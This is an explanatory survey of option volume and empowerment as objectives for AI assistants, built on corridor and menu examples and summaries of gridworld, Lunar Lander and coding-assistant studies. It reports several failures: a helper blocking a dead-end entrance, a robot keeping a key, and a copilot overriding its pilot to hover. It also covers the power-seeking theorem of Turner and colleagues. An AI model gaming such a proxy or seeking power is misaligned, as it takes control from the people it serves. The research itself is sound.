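# Option volume as an objective for AI systems, and how it can fail

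## What are an agent's options, and what would it mean to make them an objective?

An agent's options are the outcomes it could bring about from its current situation, and together they form its option set. The agent may be a person, an animal, a robot or a piece of software, and the outcomes may be places, possessions, finished documents or anything else included in a model of the world. Option volume is a general term for any measure of the set's size. Since the mid-2000s, researchers in artificial life, robotics and AI safety have proposed such measures as objectives, meaning the score an artificial agent tries to raise. Some researchers want the agent to enlarge an option set, while others only want it to avoid shrinking one.

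The intuition that it is better to have more options is older than the mathematics used to formalize it. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not to. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open, and without comparing how their lives might go with and without one. The cybernetician Heinz von Foerster turned the same intuition into a rule of conduct, "I shall act always so as to increase the total number of choices", which *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites as a forerunner.

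Designers of AI assistants like the idea because it doesn't require an account of what people want. An assistant usually guesses a person's goal from their actions and then helps with that goal. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) points out that the guess can fail when the real goal is missing from the list the assistant considers. An assistant that works on the person's options doesn't need such a list. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) makes only one structural assumption, that the environment includes human actions. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) assumes somewhat more, because its AI has a model of how people would behave if they had a given goal, though it doesn't form beliefs about which goal anyone has.

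The worry is that a machine can raise a number that stands for freedom without giving anyone freedom.

### A corridor with four rooms

A small example will introduce the vocabulary. A person stands in a corridor with four rooms. Rooms 1, 2 and 3 are open and room 4 is locked. The key hangs on a hook that only a robot can reach. In each time step, the person and the robot each take one action.

A *state* is a complete description of the modelled world at one moment. Here it consists of the locations of the person, the robot and the key. It leaves out the colour of the walls because nothing in the model depends on it. An *action* is what an agent does in one step. The person can stay put or go through a door, and the robot can wait, take the key off the hook or hand it over. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each possible next state, given the present state and both actions. In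 the simplest version of the corridor, every chance is 0 or 1. Trying the door of room 2 always works, and trying the door of room 4 without the key never does.

A *policy* is a rule that determines how an agent acts in each state, possibly at random. "Always wait" is a policy for the robot, and so is "fetch the key, then hand it over". *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses the same ingredients for one robot and one human. The human's policy depends on the state and on a goal, but the robot's policy depends only on the state because the robot cannot observe the goal.

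While the key is on its hook, the person can be in any of three rooms one step from now, or still in the corridor, which makes four possible places. Once the person holds the key, they can reach four rooms, which makes five places with the corridor.

The *horizon* is the number of steps ahead we choose to count. Suppose the robot's policy is to take the key in step one and hand it to the person in step two, so that the person can enter room 4 in step three. With a horizon of one or two steps from the start, the person can reach four places whether the robot helps or waits, so a robot that compared its policies by that count alone would have no reason to prefer helping. With a horizon of three steps, the person can reach five places if the robot helps and four if it waits.

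In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained a helper in a simulated grid to increase the choices of another agent, whose target was an apple at the end of a dead-end passage. With a long horizon and enough weight on later steps, the helper kept out of the way. With a short horizon and heavy weight on later steps, it blocked the entrance to the passage, because an agent inside a dead end has few places to go next.

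The *reachable set* contains the states an agent can get to from its present state within the horizon. The places above are only part of a state, which also records where the robot and the key are. Counting whole states would wrongly let the robot add to the total by wandering up and down the corridor. Franzmeyer and colleagues dealt with this problem in their own measure by subtracting the variety that comes from the helper's own actions.

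The *option set* is narrower in another way, because it contains only the outcomes an agent could bring about by its own choice. If the robot carries the person into room 4 whatever they do, the person ends up in room 4, but room 4 was not one of their options. Du and colleagues describe a hallway blocked by heavy objects, where a robot could either move the objects aside or carry the person past them, and the person is still the main actor only in the first case. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) makes a related point against measures based only on which states remain accessible. A state can stay accessible while other agents do all the work of getting there, so a person's own actions may come to matter less and less without changing such a measure.

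An option also counts even if the agent never uses it. Yang and colleagues imagine two agents locked in separate rooms, where only one agent has a key. The agent with the key can reach more states, even if it never leaves its room.

Counting doors or actions is the wrong way to measure an agent's options, because several of them can lead to the same place. Du and colleagues draw a person facing four doors that a robot can open. One door is too small for the person and two others lead to the same location, so opening all four gives the person no more than opening the right two. Salge and colleagues use a maze in which an agent can step in four directions or stay still. Over five steps, the agent has 5⁵ = 3,125 possible sequences of actions, but these reach at most 61 squares, and fewer where walls block the way.

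### Channels, bits and mutual information

Counting options works as long as each action has only one possible result. When results depend on chance, researchers mostly use information theory, the mathematics that Claude Shannon developed in 1948 for communication over noisy lines.

A *channel* is anything that carries a signal from an input to an output, such as a telephone line. To measure an agent's options, researchers treat the world as a channel whose input is what the agent does and whose output is the state that follows.

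A *bit* is the amount of information that settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. Four equally likely possibilities take two bits, eight take three, and in general *n* take log₂ *n*. The person's four places are therefore 2 bits, and the key raises this to log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. Because the scale is logarithmic, an extra room adds fewer bits to a large set than to a small one. Heitzig and Potham arrive at the same scale by counting goals instead of places. In their measure, a person who can choose among *k* goals and be sure of attaining whichever one they choose has log₂ *k* bits of power.

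*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For an observer who cannot see the person choose, the mutual information between action and outcome is the average amount by which learning where the person ended up reduces uncertainty about what the person did. Knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the outcome by the same average amount. In the simple corridor, the outcome identifies the action exactly, so the mutual information is the full 2 bits if the person is equally likely to pick each of the four places.

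Now suppose the door of room 3 jams half the time and leaves the person in the corridor. If they still choose evenly among the four places, the uncertainty about where they will end up is about 1.91 bits. Some of that uncertainty comes from the jam. Choosing room 3 has two equally likely outcomes, which is one bit of uncertainty, and the person chooses it a quarter of the time, so on average a quarter of a bit remains even when their choice is known. Subtracting it leaves about 1.66 bits of mutual information. The jam has reduced the total by roughly a third of a bit, although the person can still reach all four places.

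That figure depends on how often the person tries each door. It reaches its maximum, 1.70 bits, when the person tries the unreliable door about 15 per cent of the time instead of 25. This maximum is called the *channel capacity*. When the input is an agent's action and the output is a later state, it is called *empowerment*.

The mutual information between actions and outcomes can be zero even when an agent has many actions or could reach many outcomes. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes an agent with a hundred actions that all have the same effect. The mutual information is zero because the outcome gives no clue to the action. It is also zero if the robot rolls a die and carries the person to whichever place comes up. The person turns up all over the building, but their choices have no effect on where they end up.

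### Whose options count, and what the robot does with them

"Make options the objective" is too vague for a robot to follow. The designer has to decide whether to count the AI's own options, those of one user, or everyone's. The designer also has to decide whether to maximise the resulting number, keep it above a floor, or penalise losses.

The difference shows up in the corridor when the robot has a job of its own. It has to deliver a loaded trolley, and the nearest spot to leave it is across the door of room 2. The trolley is too heavy for the person to move, but the robot can push it ahead of itself into the room. The table gives the number of places each of them can be one step after the robot finishes what it is doing.

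| What the robot does | Person's places | Robot's places |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | 4 | 4 |
| Fetches the key and keeps it | 4 | 5 |
| Fetches the key and hands it to the person | 5 | 4 |
| Leaves the trolley across the door of room 2 | 3 | 4 |

A robot that maximises its own count takes the key and keeps it, because its score doesn't depend on whether the person ever gets into room 4. If it maximises the person's count instead, it gives them the key, even though it can then reach one fewer room itself.

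With a floor of four places for the person, the robot can leave the key on its hook, because the person already has four. It makes its delivery and leaves the trolley somewhere that doesn't block the door. With a floor of three, it can block the door. Under a penalty for the person's losses, the robot still gains nothing by fetching the key, and it keeps the door of room 2 clear unless the longer trip would lower its score more than the penalty for a lost room. If the same penalty applies to the robot's own count instead, it can block the door without penalty, because it can still get in. Heitzig and Potham make this criticism of existing impact penalties, which lower an AI's score for changing what can still be reached or achieved. They object that these penalties measure lost options from the AI's side rather than the human's.

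Counting everyone's options is harder. Suppose a colleague stands in the same corridor with the only key, so the colleague can reach five places and the person can reach four. A robot that maximises the person's count can take the key and give it to the person, or it can unlock room 4 and leave the door open. Either action lets the person reach five places, but handing over the key takes a room away from the colleague. A robot that maximises the total for both people leaves the door open, because that gives a total of ten places instead of nine. But if the door locks itself whenever it closes, the total is nine whoever has the key, and the robot needs another rule to decide who should have it.

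Researchers have studied most of these possibilities. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, measured an organism's own options and suggested that they could indicate the direction in which its senses and movements evolve. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, also study an agent's own options, but they argue that agents with many different goals would tend to keep these options open without being told to. Du and colleagues and Franzmeyer and colleagues measure the options of the agent being helped. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, use empowerment both to preserve the robot and to protect its human partner.

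Yang and colleagues train an assistant to increase one user's options, then check how this affects the options of a bystander, someone the assistant affects but is not meant to help. Heitzig and Potham want the AI to count the power of every human it affects. An informal forum proposal, *Optimizing for Agency?*, combines an objective with a constraint: the AI would maximise each person's options on condition that it does not reduce anyone else's.

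The number can also be part of a larger score. Du and colleagues add the human's empowerment, multiplied by a weight, to an ordinary reward for things such as avoiding collisions. In the corridor example, that weight would determine whether the robot interrupts its delivery to fetch the key.

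## How can the size of an option set be measured?

To weigh a person's options against other rewards, a designer needs a number that measures those options. Researchers have proposed several: a count of reachable states, the volume of a reachable region, empowerment, POWER and capability-based power. These measures can rank two situations differently by the options they offer a person, as an example with two imaginary menus will show.

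Menu A has four doors that always work, each leading to a different room. Menu B has eight doors, also to different rooms, but each works only half the time. A person picks one door and stays wherever it takes them. If the door fails, they end up in a broken state that nobody wants, which is the same for every door.

### Counts and volumes

The simplest measure is the number of states in the reachable set. Menu A scores 4, and Menu B scores 8, or 9 if the designer counts the broken state. Menu B would score the same even if its doors worked only one time in a million, because a count leaves out how likely each outcome is.

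A count doesn't help when the state consists of continuous quantities, such as a position and a velocity, because the reachable set then usually contains infinitely many points. Its volume can take the place of the count. Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering physical systems, has an exact formula for one important case. Suppose the state *x* is a list of *d* numbers that changes by a linear rule:

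next *x* = F*x* + G*u*

Here *u* is the control input, the matrix F describes how the system moves by itself, and the matrix G describes how the input affects it. Suppose also that the agent has a limited energy budget, so that the squares of its inputs over *n* steps can add up to at most *b*. The reachable states then fill an ellipsoid, centred on the point where the system would drift without any input. A matrix called the controllability Gramian gives the ellipsoid its shape:

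W = GGᵀ + (FG)(FG)ᵀ + … + (Fⁿ⁻¹G)(Fⁿ⁻¹G)ᵀ

Each term records how far an input at one step can move the final state. The volume is

volume = *c* × *b*^(*d*/2) × √(det W)

where det W is the determinant of W and *c* is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in *d* dimensions, which is π when *d* = 2.

A cart starts at rest on a track, and an agent has a budget of 1 for pushing it. In each step, the cart's position changes by its current velocity, and a push changes its velocity. With one step, the push affects only the velocity, so the reachable set is a line segment with zero area, even though the agent has infinitely many pushes to choose from. With two steps, the first push changes both the final position and the final velocity, while the second changes only the velocity. The determinant is 1 and the area is π, or about 3.1. With three steps, the determinant is 6 and the area is π√6, or about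 7.7.

### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. In their original form, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe it, the agent fixes a sequence of *n* actions in advance and only the state after the last one matters:

empowerment(*s*) = maximum of I(A₁…Aₙ ; Sₙ), starting from *s*

I is mutual information, and the maximum runs over every way of choosing the action sequences at random.

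In menu A, a person who chooses each door with equal probability produces four equally likely outcomes, and each outcome shows which door was chosen. Empowerment is therefore log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

In menu B, a person who chooses evenly among the eight doors ends up in the broken state half the time and in each room one time in sixteen. The uncertainty about the outcome is ½ × log₂ 2 + 8 × (1/16) × log₂ 16 = 2.5 bits. Once an observer knows which door the person chose, one bit of uncertainty remains, because the door works only half the time. The mutual information is therefore 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 bits. Favouring some doors over others can't raise it, since all eight are equally reliable. Averaging over the outcomes gives the same answer, because half the time the door works and the room shows which of the eight doors was chosen (3 bits), and half the time it fails and the outcome shows nothing about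 the choice (0 bits).

When each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable states. Turner and colleagues quote this result from Salge and colleagues.

Turner and colleagues object that the original definition of empowerment takes only the last state into account. They compare two small worlds in which an agent passes through an intermediate state on its way to a final one. The agent can pick the best intermediate state and the best final state independently in only one of these worlds, yet empowerment is the same in both at every horizon. In another example, empowerment alternates between one value for odd horizons and another for even ones, so it never settles on a long-run value. They suggest that a capacity based on whole paths might fix this. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use such a version, in which the agent can also react to what it sees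 along the way. Both versions give the same numbers for the menus, where the person acts once.

### POWER

A measure can also start from what an agent could achieve. Attainable utility is the value an agent could get for a given goal if it pursued that goal from here. Turner and colleagues represent a goal by a reward function R, which assigns a number to every state, and they average attainable utility over many reward functions:

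POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V(*s*) − R(*s*)]

V(*s*) is the most reward an agent starting in *s* could expect to collect. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Subtracting R(*s*) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front keeps the result on the scale of a single reward, even when γ is close to 1.

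On the menus, the person stays wherever they end up, so the formula for POWER reduces to the average reward of the final state when they pick the best door. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The best of *k* such rewards averages *k*/(*k* + 1).

Menu A therefore scores 4/5 = 0.80. In menu B, the best of the eight rooms is worth 8/9 on average, but the person reaches it half the time. The broken state receives a random reward like any other state, with an average of 0.5. Menu B therefore scores ½ × 8/9 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.69. If the designer sets the reward of the broken state to zero, since nobody wants it, menu B's score falls to 0.44.

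POWER depends on which reward functions go into the average, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. If the only reward function in the average rewards staying in a dead end, that dead end has the highest possible POWER. The menu example uses a uniform distribution, which treats every state as equally likely to be valuable. This assumption is convenient but isn't based on evidence about people.

The formula also assumes that the agent always finds the best policy. Turner and colleagues give the example of a lottery, where some policy leads a person to buy the winning ticket, but it would be odd to say that the person has the power to win. Their variant instead uses the policy the agent would actually follow for each goal, and its value rises as the agent learns more about its surroundings.

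### Capability-based power

Heitzig and Potham make the person's actual behaviour part of the measure from the start. For them, a goal is a set of states in which the person would have what they want, and a goal family is the list of goals under consideration. The capability C(*s*, *g*) measures how well the person would attain goal *g* from state *s* if they were pursuing it. It equals 1 if the goal already holds and 0 if the process has ended without it. In any other state,

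C(*s*, *g*) = γ × average of C(*s*′, *g*) over the possible next states *s*′

Capability is thus the probability of attaining the goal, discounted for delay. The average uses a model of how the person behaves when pursuing that goal, including their mistakes. Individual power then combines the capabilities:

I(*s*) = log₂ Σ C(*s*, *g*)^ζ, summed over all goals *g*

The exponent ζ (zeta) controls how much reliability matters.

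With the rooms as goals and no discount, the person can attain each of four goals with certainty in menu A, so the sum is 4 for any ζ, or 2 bits. In menu B, the person can attain each of eight goals with probability one half. At ζ = 1 the sum is 8 × ½ = 4, or 2 bits. At ζ = 2 it is 8 × ¼ = 2, or 1 bit. A discount would lower both menus' scores by the same number of bits, so it wouldn't change the comparison.

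| Measure | Menu A | Menu B |
|---|---|---|
| Count of reachable rooms | 4 | 8 |
| Empowerment | 2 bits | 1.5 bits |
| POWER, uniform rewards | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Capability-based power, ζ = 1 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Capability-based power, ζ = 2 | 2 bits | 1 bit |

Heitzig and Potham choose between these measures by stating axioms, which are conditions that any acceptable measure should satisfy. They start with four fairly weak ones. Power should depend only on how attainable the goals are, not on what they are called. It should rise smoothly when any goal becomes more attainable. A goal that is equally attainable in two states should make no difference when their power is compared. Adding a goal that the person can't attain should change nothing. Any measure that meets all four conditions is an increasing function of a sum with one term for each goal.

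Three stronger axioms then settle the formula:

- *Delay invariance.* If one state gives more power than another, it should still do so when all capabilities shrink by the same factor, as they would after an equal delay. This makes each term in the sum a power of C. Logarithms and negative exponents would also survive the shrinking, but they aren't defined for a goal with a capability of zero.
- *Reliability preference.* Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one should increase power. This forces ζ above 1.
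- *Composition additivity.* If the person plays two games that don't affect each other, their power in the combined game should be the sum of their powers in each. Someone who can choose any of 4 rooms and, separately, any of 8 meals can attain 32 combinations, and log₂ 32 = 2 + 3. Only a logarithm turns products into sums in this way.

The reliability preference axiom breaks the tie between the menus, and it is easier to dispute than the other axioms. For example, one person might have an even chance of attaining either of two goals, while another has an 80 per cent chance of attaining one and a 20 per cent chance of attaining the other. With ζ = 2, the sum is 0.50 for the first person and 0.68 for the second, so the second has more power. The axiom requires this ranking even if the goal the second person cares about is the unlikely one.

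Suppose the person's goal is equally likely to be any of the eight rooms in menu B, and menu A leads to four of those rooms. They can get what they want half the time with either menu, because menu A includes their room half the time, while menu B always includes it but the door works only half the time. Capability-based power at ζ = 1 is a tie for the same reason. At ζ = 2, one certain option is worth four options that work half the time, so menu B would need sixteen doors to match menu A. If its eight doors worked 60 per cent of the time, this person would do better with menu B, but at ζ = 2 it would still score only 1.53 bits, against 2 bits for menu A.

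Heitzig and Potham recommend ζ = 2 on grounds of symmetry. If the outcome is equally likely to be any of *k* whatever the person does, the formula gives (1 − ζ) × log₂ *k*. They interpret this as a case where nature has all the power and the person has none. Since full control gives log₂ *k*, they argue that this case should give −log₂ *k*, which requires ζ = 2. A robot that picks one of four rooms at random and carries the person there would then leave them with −2 bits. The symmetry doesn't show how many unreliable options a person would accept in exchange for a reliable one.

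Power also depends on the behaviour model. Suppose the person in menu A picks the door they intended only 90 per cent of the time. At ζ = 2, their power falls from 2 bits to log₂(4 × 0.81) = 1.70 bits. Their empowerment stays at 2 bits because it measures what an ideal user could do with the doors.

### The answer depends on how the designer describes the world

Calculating any of these numbers requires a model of the world, and two models of the same building can give different results.

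Suppose room 1 of menu A contains a dial with ten positions. The model has four final states if the designer leaves the dial out and thirteen if the designer includes it, because room 1 then becomes ten states. The table shows what happens to each measure if the dial spins to a random position when the person enters, and if the person can choose the position instead.

| Measure | Dial left out | Dial set by chance | Dial set by the person |
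|---|---|---|---|
| Count of reachable states | 4 | 13 | 13 |
| Empowerment | 2 bits | 2 bits | 3.70 bits |
| POWER, uniform rewards | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Capability-based power, ζ = 2, every final state a goal | 2 bits | 1.63 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Capability-based power, ζ = 2, the four rooms as goals | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |

The count more than triples even if the person has no control over the dial. Random detail does not raise empowerment, because a random dial position carries no information about which door the person chose. Empowerment does rise once the person can set the dial, whether or not anyone cares about its position. POWER falls slightly when the dial is random, because the reward in room 1 is then an average over ten positions and the person can no longer rely on a good outcome there.

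Only capability-based power with a fixed list of four goals stays the same throughout. It does so because of the list, which somebody has to write. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the measure is distorted if the list divides some goals into many more variants than others. One remedy they consider is to make every possible state a goal, which removes the need for a separate list. But the dial then affects the measure again, as the fourth row of the table shows.

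The goal list also affects the comparison between the menus. Heitzig and Potham normally require every state to belong to at least one goal, so that power never falls below zero. The menu example breaks this rule because none of its goals includes the broken state. Counting the broken state as a goal, even though nobody wants it, raises menu B to log₂ 4.5 = 2.17 bits at ζ = 1, which puts it above menu A.

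Volumes depend on units. If the designer measures the cart's position in centimetres instead of metres, every area becomes a hundred times larger. This doesn't change which of two regions is bigger, because both grow by the same factor. But it matters when the designer adds the area to a reward for something else, because the same weight now makes the area count a hundred times as much.

A change of scale that isn't uniform can reverse which of two option sets measures as larger. Suppose one person can reach any point between 1 and 10 kilometres along a road, and another can reach any point between 100 and 120. The second person's stretch is longer, at 20 kilometres against 9. On a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase in distance takes up the same length, the first person's stretch is more than twelve times as long. Empowerment avoids this problem because renaming or rescaling outcomes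 doesn't change how much information they give about the action.

Measured empowerment depends on what counts as an action and what counts as an outcome. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) computes empowerment through a "lens" that specifies which features of the final state count as the outcome. The paper also includes a deliberately misleading case, in which a fixed external schedule drives the changes in a small simulated world and the agent has no choice. The agent's empowerment is 0 bits if the schedule is modelled as part of the world, and 1 bit if it is wrongly modelled as the agent's own action.

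### From capability to empowerment

Capability and empowerment can give different results, but they are provably connected. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues link them through *goal revelation*, the mutual information between a person's goal and the trajectory, which is the sequence of states that follows. Goal revelation is the average number of bits that an observer who doesn't know the goal learns about it by watching the trajectory. In menu A, the observer learns the goal when the person enters a room, so goal revelation is 2 bits. In menu B, the observer learns 3 bits when the door works and nothing when it fails, so goal revelation is 1.5 bits.

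The theorem is a chain of inequalities:

floor from capability ≤ goal revelation ≤ effective empowerment ≤ empowerment

Effective empowerment measures how much information the person's actions carry into future states under the policy they actually follow. It can't exceed empowerment, which is the maximum of this quantity over a set of behaviours that includes the person's own.

Goal revelation can't exceed effective empowerment. A goal affects the world only through what the person does, so an observer can't learn more about the goal from the trajectory than the actions put into it. States also influence actions, because people react to what they see, and the proof must account for this. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do so with directed information, a version of mutual information that counts only the influence of earlier actions on later states.

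The floor comes from a guessing argument. Suppose the observer waits to see which goal the trajectory satisfies and guesses that one. They are right at least as often as the person succeeds, so high capability means few wrong guesses. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns a limit on wrong guesses into a limit on the uncertainty that can remain. For *N* goals and individual power I between 0 and log₂ *N*, the result is

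floor = *q* × I + (1 − *q*) × log₂((*N* − 2^I)/(*N* − 1)), where *q* = 2^I/*N*

When the person can attain every goal with certainty, as in menu A, *q* is 1 and the floor is log₂ *N*, the most that anyone could learn about the goal. All four quantities in menu A's chain equal 2 bits. For menu B the floor is correct but far from tight: it is 0.60 bits at ζ = 1 and 0.08 bits at ζ = 2, while the other three quantities are all 1.5 bits.

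The chain guarantees that if an assistant enables a person to reliably achieve many different goals, it also gives them a certain amount of empowerment. Raising capability-based power always raises the guaranteed minimum, but the actual amount of revelation may still fall, as long as it stays above that minimum. However, a person can have a great deal of empowerment without being able to achieve any of their goals, and the constructions that prove this matter most for an assistant that optimises empowerment.

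The floor also requires three conditions that the rest of the chain doesn't: no trajectory satisfies two goals, no goal is attained before anyone acts, and the observer initially considers every goal equally likely. Real goals often overlap, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a second floor for that case. It compares how often people attain the goal they pursue with how often a trajectory would satisfy a goal by chance. In menu B these rates are 1/2 and 1/16, so the second floor is 1.05 bits, much closer to the true 1.5 than the first floor.

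The chain contains a floor computed from capability-based power, not that power itself, so it does not show that capability-based power is smaller than empowerment. Heitzig and Potham prove that capability-based power is at least as large as empowerment in a one-step choice with ζ = 1, a fully rational person and every outcome a goal. Concluding that a person "has more" of one than the other by comparing them in bits would therefore mean very little.

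Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also tested how often the quantities agree in 1,000 randomly generated environments with 50 states each. In each state, a simulated person had eight actions that could lead to five outcomes with random probabilities, and each outcome was a possible goal. The person always took the action most likely to produce the outcome they wanted. The inequalities held in all 50,000 states, as the theorem requires.

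On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits. Average capability-based power at ζ = 1 was 1.228 bits, about twice the empowerment. An observer who knew nothing would have needed 2.32 bits to identify the goal. Most of the information the observer failed to learn, 1.687 bits on average, was lost to chance in how actions turned into outcomes. Another 0.138 bits was lost because people with different goals sometimes took the same action.

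The researchers then compared which of the 50 states in each environment ranked highest on each measure. Empowerment and goal revelation ranked the same state highest in 57.8 per cent of environments, and goal revelation and the floor did so in 41.8 per cent. Two random picks from 50 states would match only 2 per cent of the time, so the agreement is stronger than Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make it sound by comparing these rates to a coin flip. When the top states differed, they were also usually close in rank. On average, the state with the highest floor ranked at the 96th percentile for goal revelation.

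These environments made agreement between the measures more likely, though. Every outcome was something a person might want, so control over things nobody wants could not inflate empowerment. Each episode lasted a single step, and the simulation contained no assistant searching for states where the measures disagree. Even so, agreement weakened as the environments grew. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, the correlation between empowerment and goal revelation fell from 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions.

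## Does an assistant that maximises a person's options help that person?

The case for maximising a person's options starts from the fact that assistants usually have to guess what the person wants. An assistant that knew the goal could help with it directly and would not need to count options. When it has to guess, the right goal may be missing from its list of possible goals. Du and colleagues point out that the guess also relies on a model of how people act, and real people don't always act as the model predicts.

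Du and colleagues tested both methods in a gridworld, a simulated floor of squares on which agents move one step at a time. A simulated person heads for a goal square, but blocks stand in the way and only the assistant can move them. The assistant sees the person and the blocks but not the goal. In one version the person starts in a corner behind two blocks, and in the other in the centre with a block on each side. The table shows how often the person reached the goal within 1,000 steps, over 100 trials with random goals. The numbers in brackets are the average number of steps in successful trials.

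| What the assistant does | Person starts in a corner | Person starts in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses between two goals, one of them right | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Guesses between two goals, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Guesses among all the squares | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximises the person's empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

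The assistants that guessed the person's goal failed when they moved a block onto it. The person then walked up to the block and waited, which gave the assistant no new clue, so nothing changed until time ran out. An assistant that maximised empowerment would move the block away, because it occupies a place the person could otherwise go.

This grid suits an assistant that maximises options, since a person trapped behind blocks needs to get out, whatever their goal is. Even so, guessing the goal was faster when the assistant had a short list that included the right one. Du and colleagues conclude that inferring the goal is better when the assistant can do it accurately, and they suggest combining the two methods.

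### Many goals, the same means

Options can stand in for an unknown goal only if having more of them usually helps. Franzmeyer and colleagues defend this assumption with *instrumental convergence*, the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as gaining resources and surviving. AI safety researchers usually cite it as a warning that machines might pursue these things too, but Franzmeyer and colleagues apply it to helping others. If nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources and more room to move, a helper can provide those without knowing the goal.

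Proponents of maximising a person's options draw on a theorem by Turner and colleagues. Suppose one action can lead to a set of future states, and a second can lead to an equivalent copy of that set plus other states. For most ways of drawing a goal at random, the second action is more likely to be the best one.

Franzmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that giving a person more options doesn't guarantee help with any particular goal. In the corridor with four rooms, the key to room 4 helps a person who wants to be in room 4. If the person is equally likely to want any of the five places, including the corridor, the key helps one time in five and otherwise makes no difference. The more an assistant knows about what the person wants, the weaker the case for expanding their options in general.

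Franzmeyer and colleagues also built a grid in which an apple lies behind a door that stays open only while the helper stands on a switch. The helper learned to open the door for the other agent, the leader, even though it got no reward when the leader reached the apple. Across three kinds of environment, helpers trained to maximise the leader's options did about as well as helpers trained to cooperate, and sometimes better.

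One of the better results came from a game of tag, in which helpers kept opponents away from the leader more successfully when trained with the choice objective than with direct supervision. Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, presumes that the choice objective gave them more frequent feedback during training. If he is right, the result shows that options are easier to learn from than the leader's goal, but not that they are a better objective.

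### A copilot for a lunar lander

Du and colleagues had already tried the idea on people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot shared the controls. It received data on the craft's motion and the player's last 20 inputs, but not on the flags' location. It could override inputs that it rated much worse than the best alternative.

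Every copilot learned from a reward for landing in the right place. Some also received a bonus for keeping the craft in states from which random thruster firings would take it to very different positions. This bonus was a rough proxy for empowerment.

The researchers first paired the copilots with four simulated pilots, each with a different flaw. The bonus raised the rate of successful landings from 8.5 to 30.7 per cent for a pilot that often chose the wrong action. It also helped a pilot that did nothing (5.9 to 9.7 per cent) and one that only steered sideways (2.8 to 10.8 per cent). It made almost no difference for a pilot that tended to repeat its last action (38.4 to 37.3 per cent).

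Twenty people then played 50 rounds with each type of copilot, without knowing how the two differed. They landed successfully in 33 per cent of rounds with the bonus and 17 per cent without it. If the bonus had no effect, a gap this large would turn up by chance less than once in 10,000 such studies.

It is less clear that the players gained control. They rated their control over the craft at 4.7 out of 7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but this difference was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for asking several questions. Players also said the copilot with the bonus made the craft more stable but gave them less control over the left and right thrusters. The player and the copilot steer the same craft, so the bonus can't measure the player's control separately from the copilot's.

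Du and colleagues also kept the bonus very small, multiplying it by 0.001, the weight that had worked best with the simulated pilots. When they raised the weight too far, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. Hovering keeps more options open than landing, because a craft in the air can still go to many places. A longer horizon might help, because a craft that runs out of fuel loses its options too. But the experiment as run supports adding a small bonus for options to the task reward, not replacing that reward.

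Four years later, *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* dealt mainly with the amount of computation needed to calculate empowerment. In its method, the assistant learns to compare two predictions of the future, one that takes the person's latest action into account and one that doesn't. The assistant's reward is the difference between them, so it scores well when the person's actions affect what happens next. The paper also studies users who change their behaviour while the assistant is learning. As in Franzmeyer and colleagues' work, the users were simulated.

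### When a coding assistant should stop

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, moved the idea from small simulated worlds to a tool people already use, a coding assistant that suggests the next stretch of a program while the programmer types. Long suggestions often start well and then go wrong because the assistant makes a decision the programmer would have made differently. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that writes the obvious part and stops when a real decision comes up.

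To train the assistant, the researchers cut a program at a random point and use a language model to estimate the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) that follows. They multiply these probabilities together in order, stopping just before the product falls below a threshold. The assistant learns to write only the text between the cut and that stopping point.

Suppose the next five tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93 and 0.30. The product is 0.84 after four tokens and 0.25 after five. With a threshold of 0.80, the assistant learns to write four tokens and leave the fifth to the programmer.

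If an observer can already guess the next token, learning what the programmer typed adds almost no information about the finished program, so the programmer's effective empowerment at that point is low. An assistant that fills in the predictable text brings the programmer sooner to a point where their choice matters.

Unpredictable text isn't always important, though. An unusual variable name can be as hard to predict as the choice of a method, even though changing the name wouldn't affect how the program runs. The stopping point also depends on how good the predictor is. Ellis and colleagues didn't give the predictor the problem the program was meant to solve. If they had, it could probably have predicted much more of the program, and the same rule would have left fewer decisions to the programmer.

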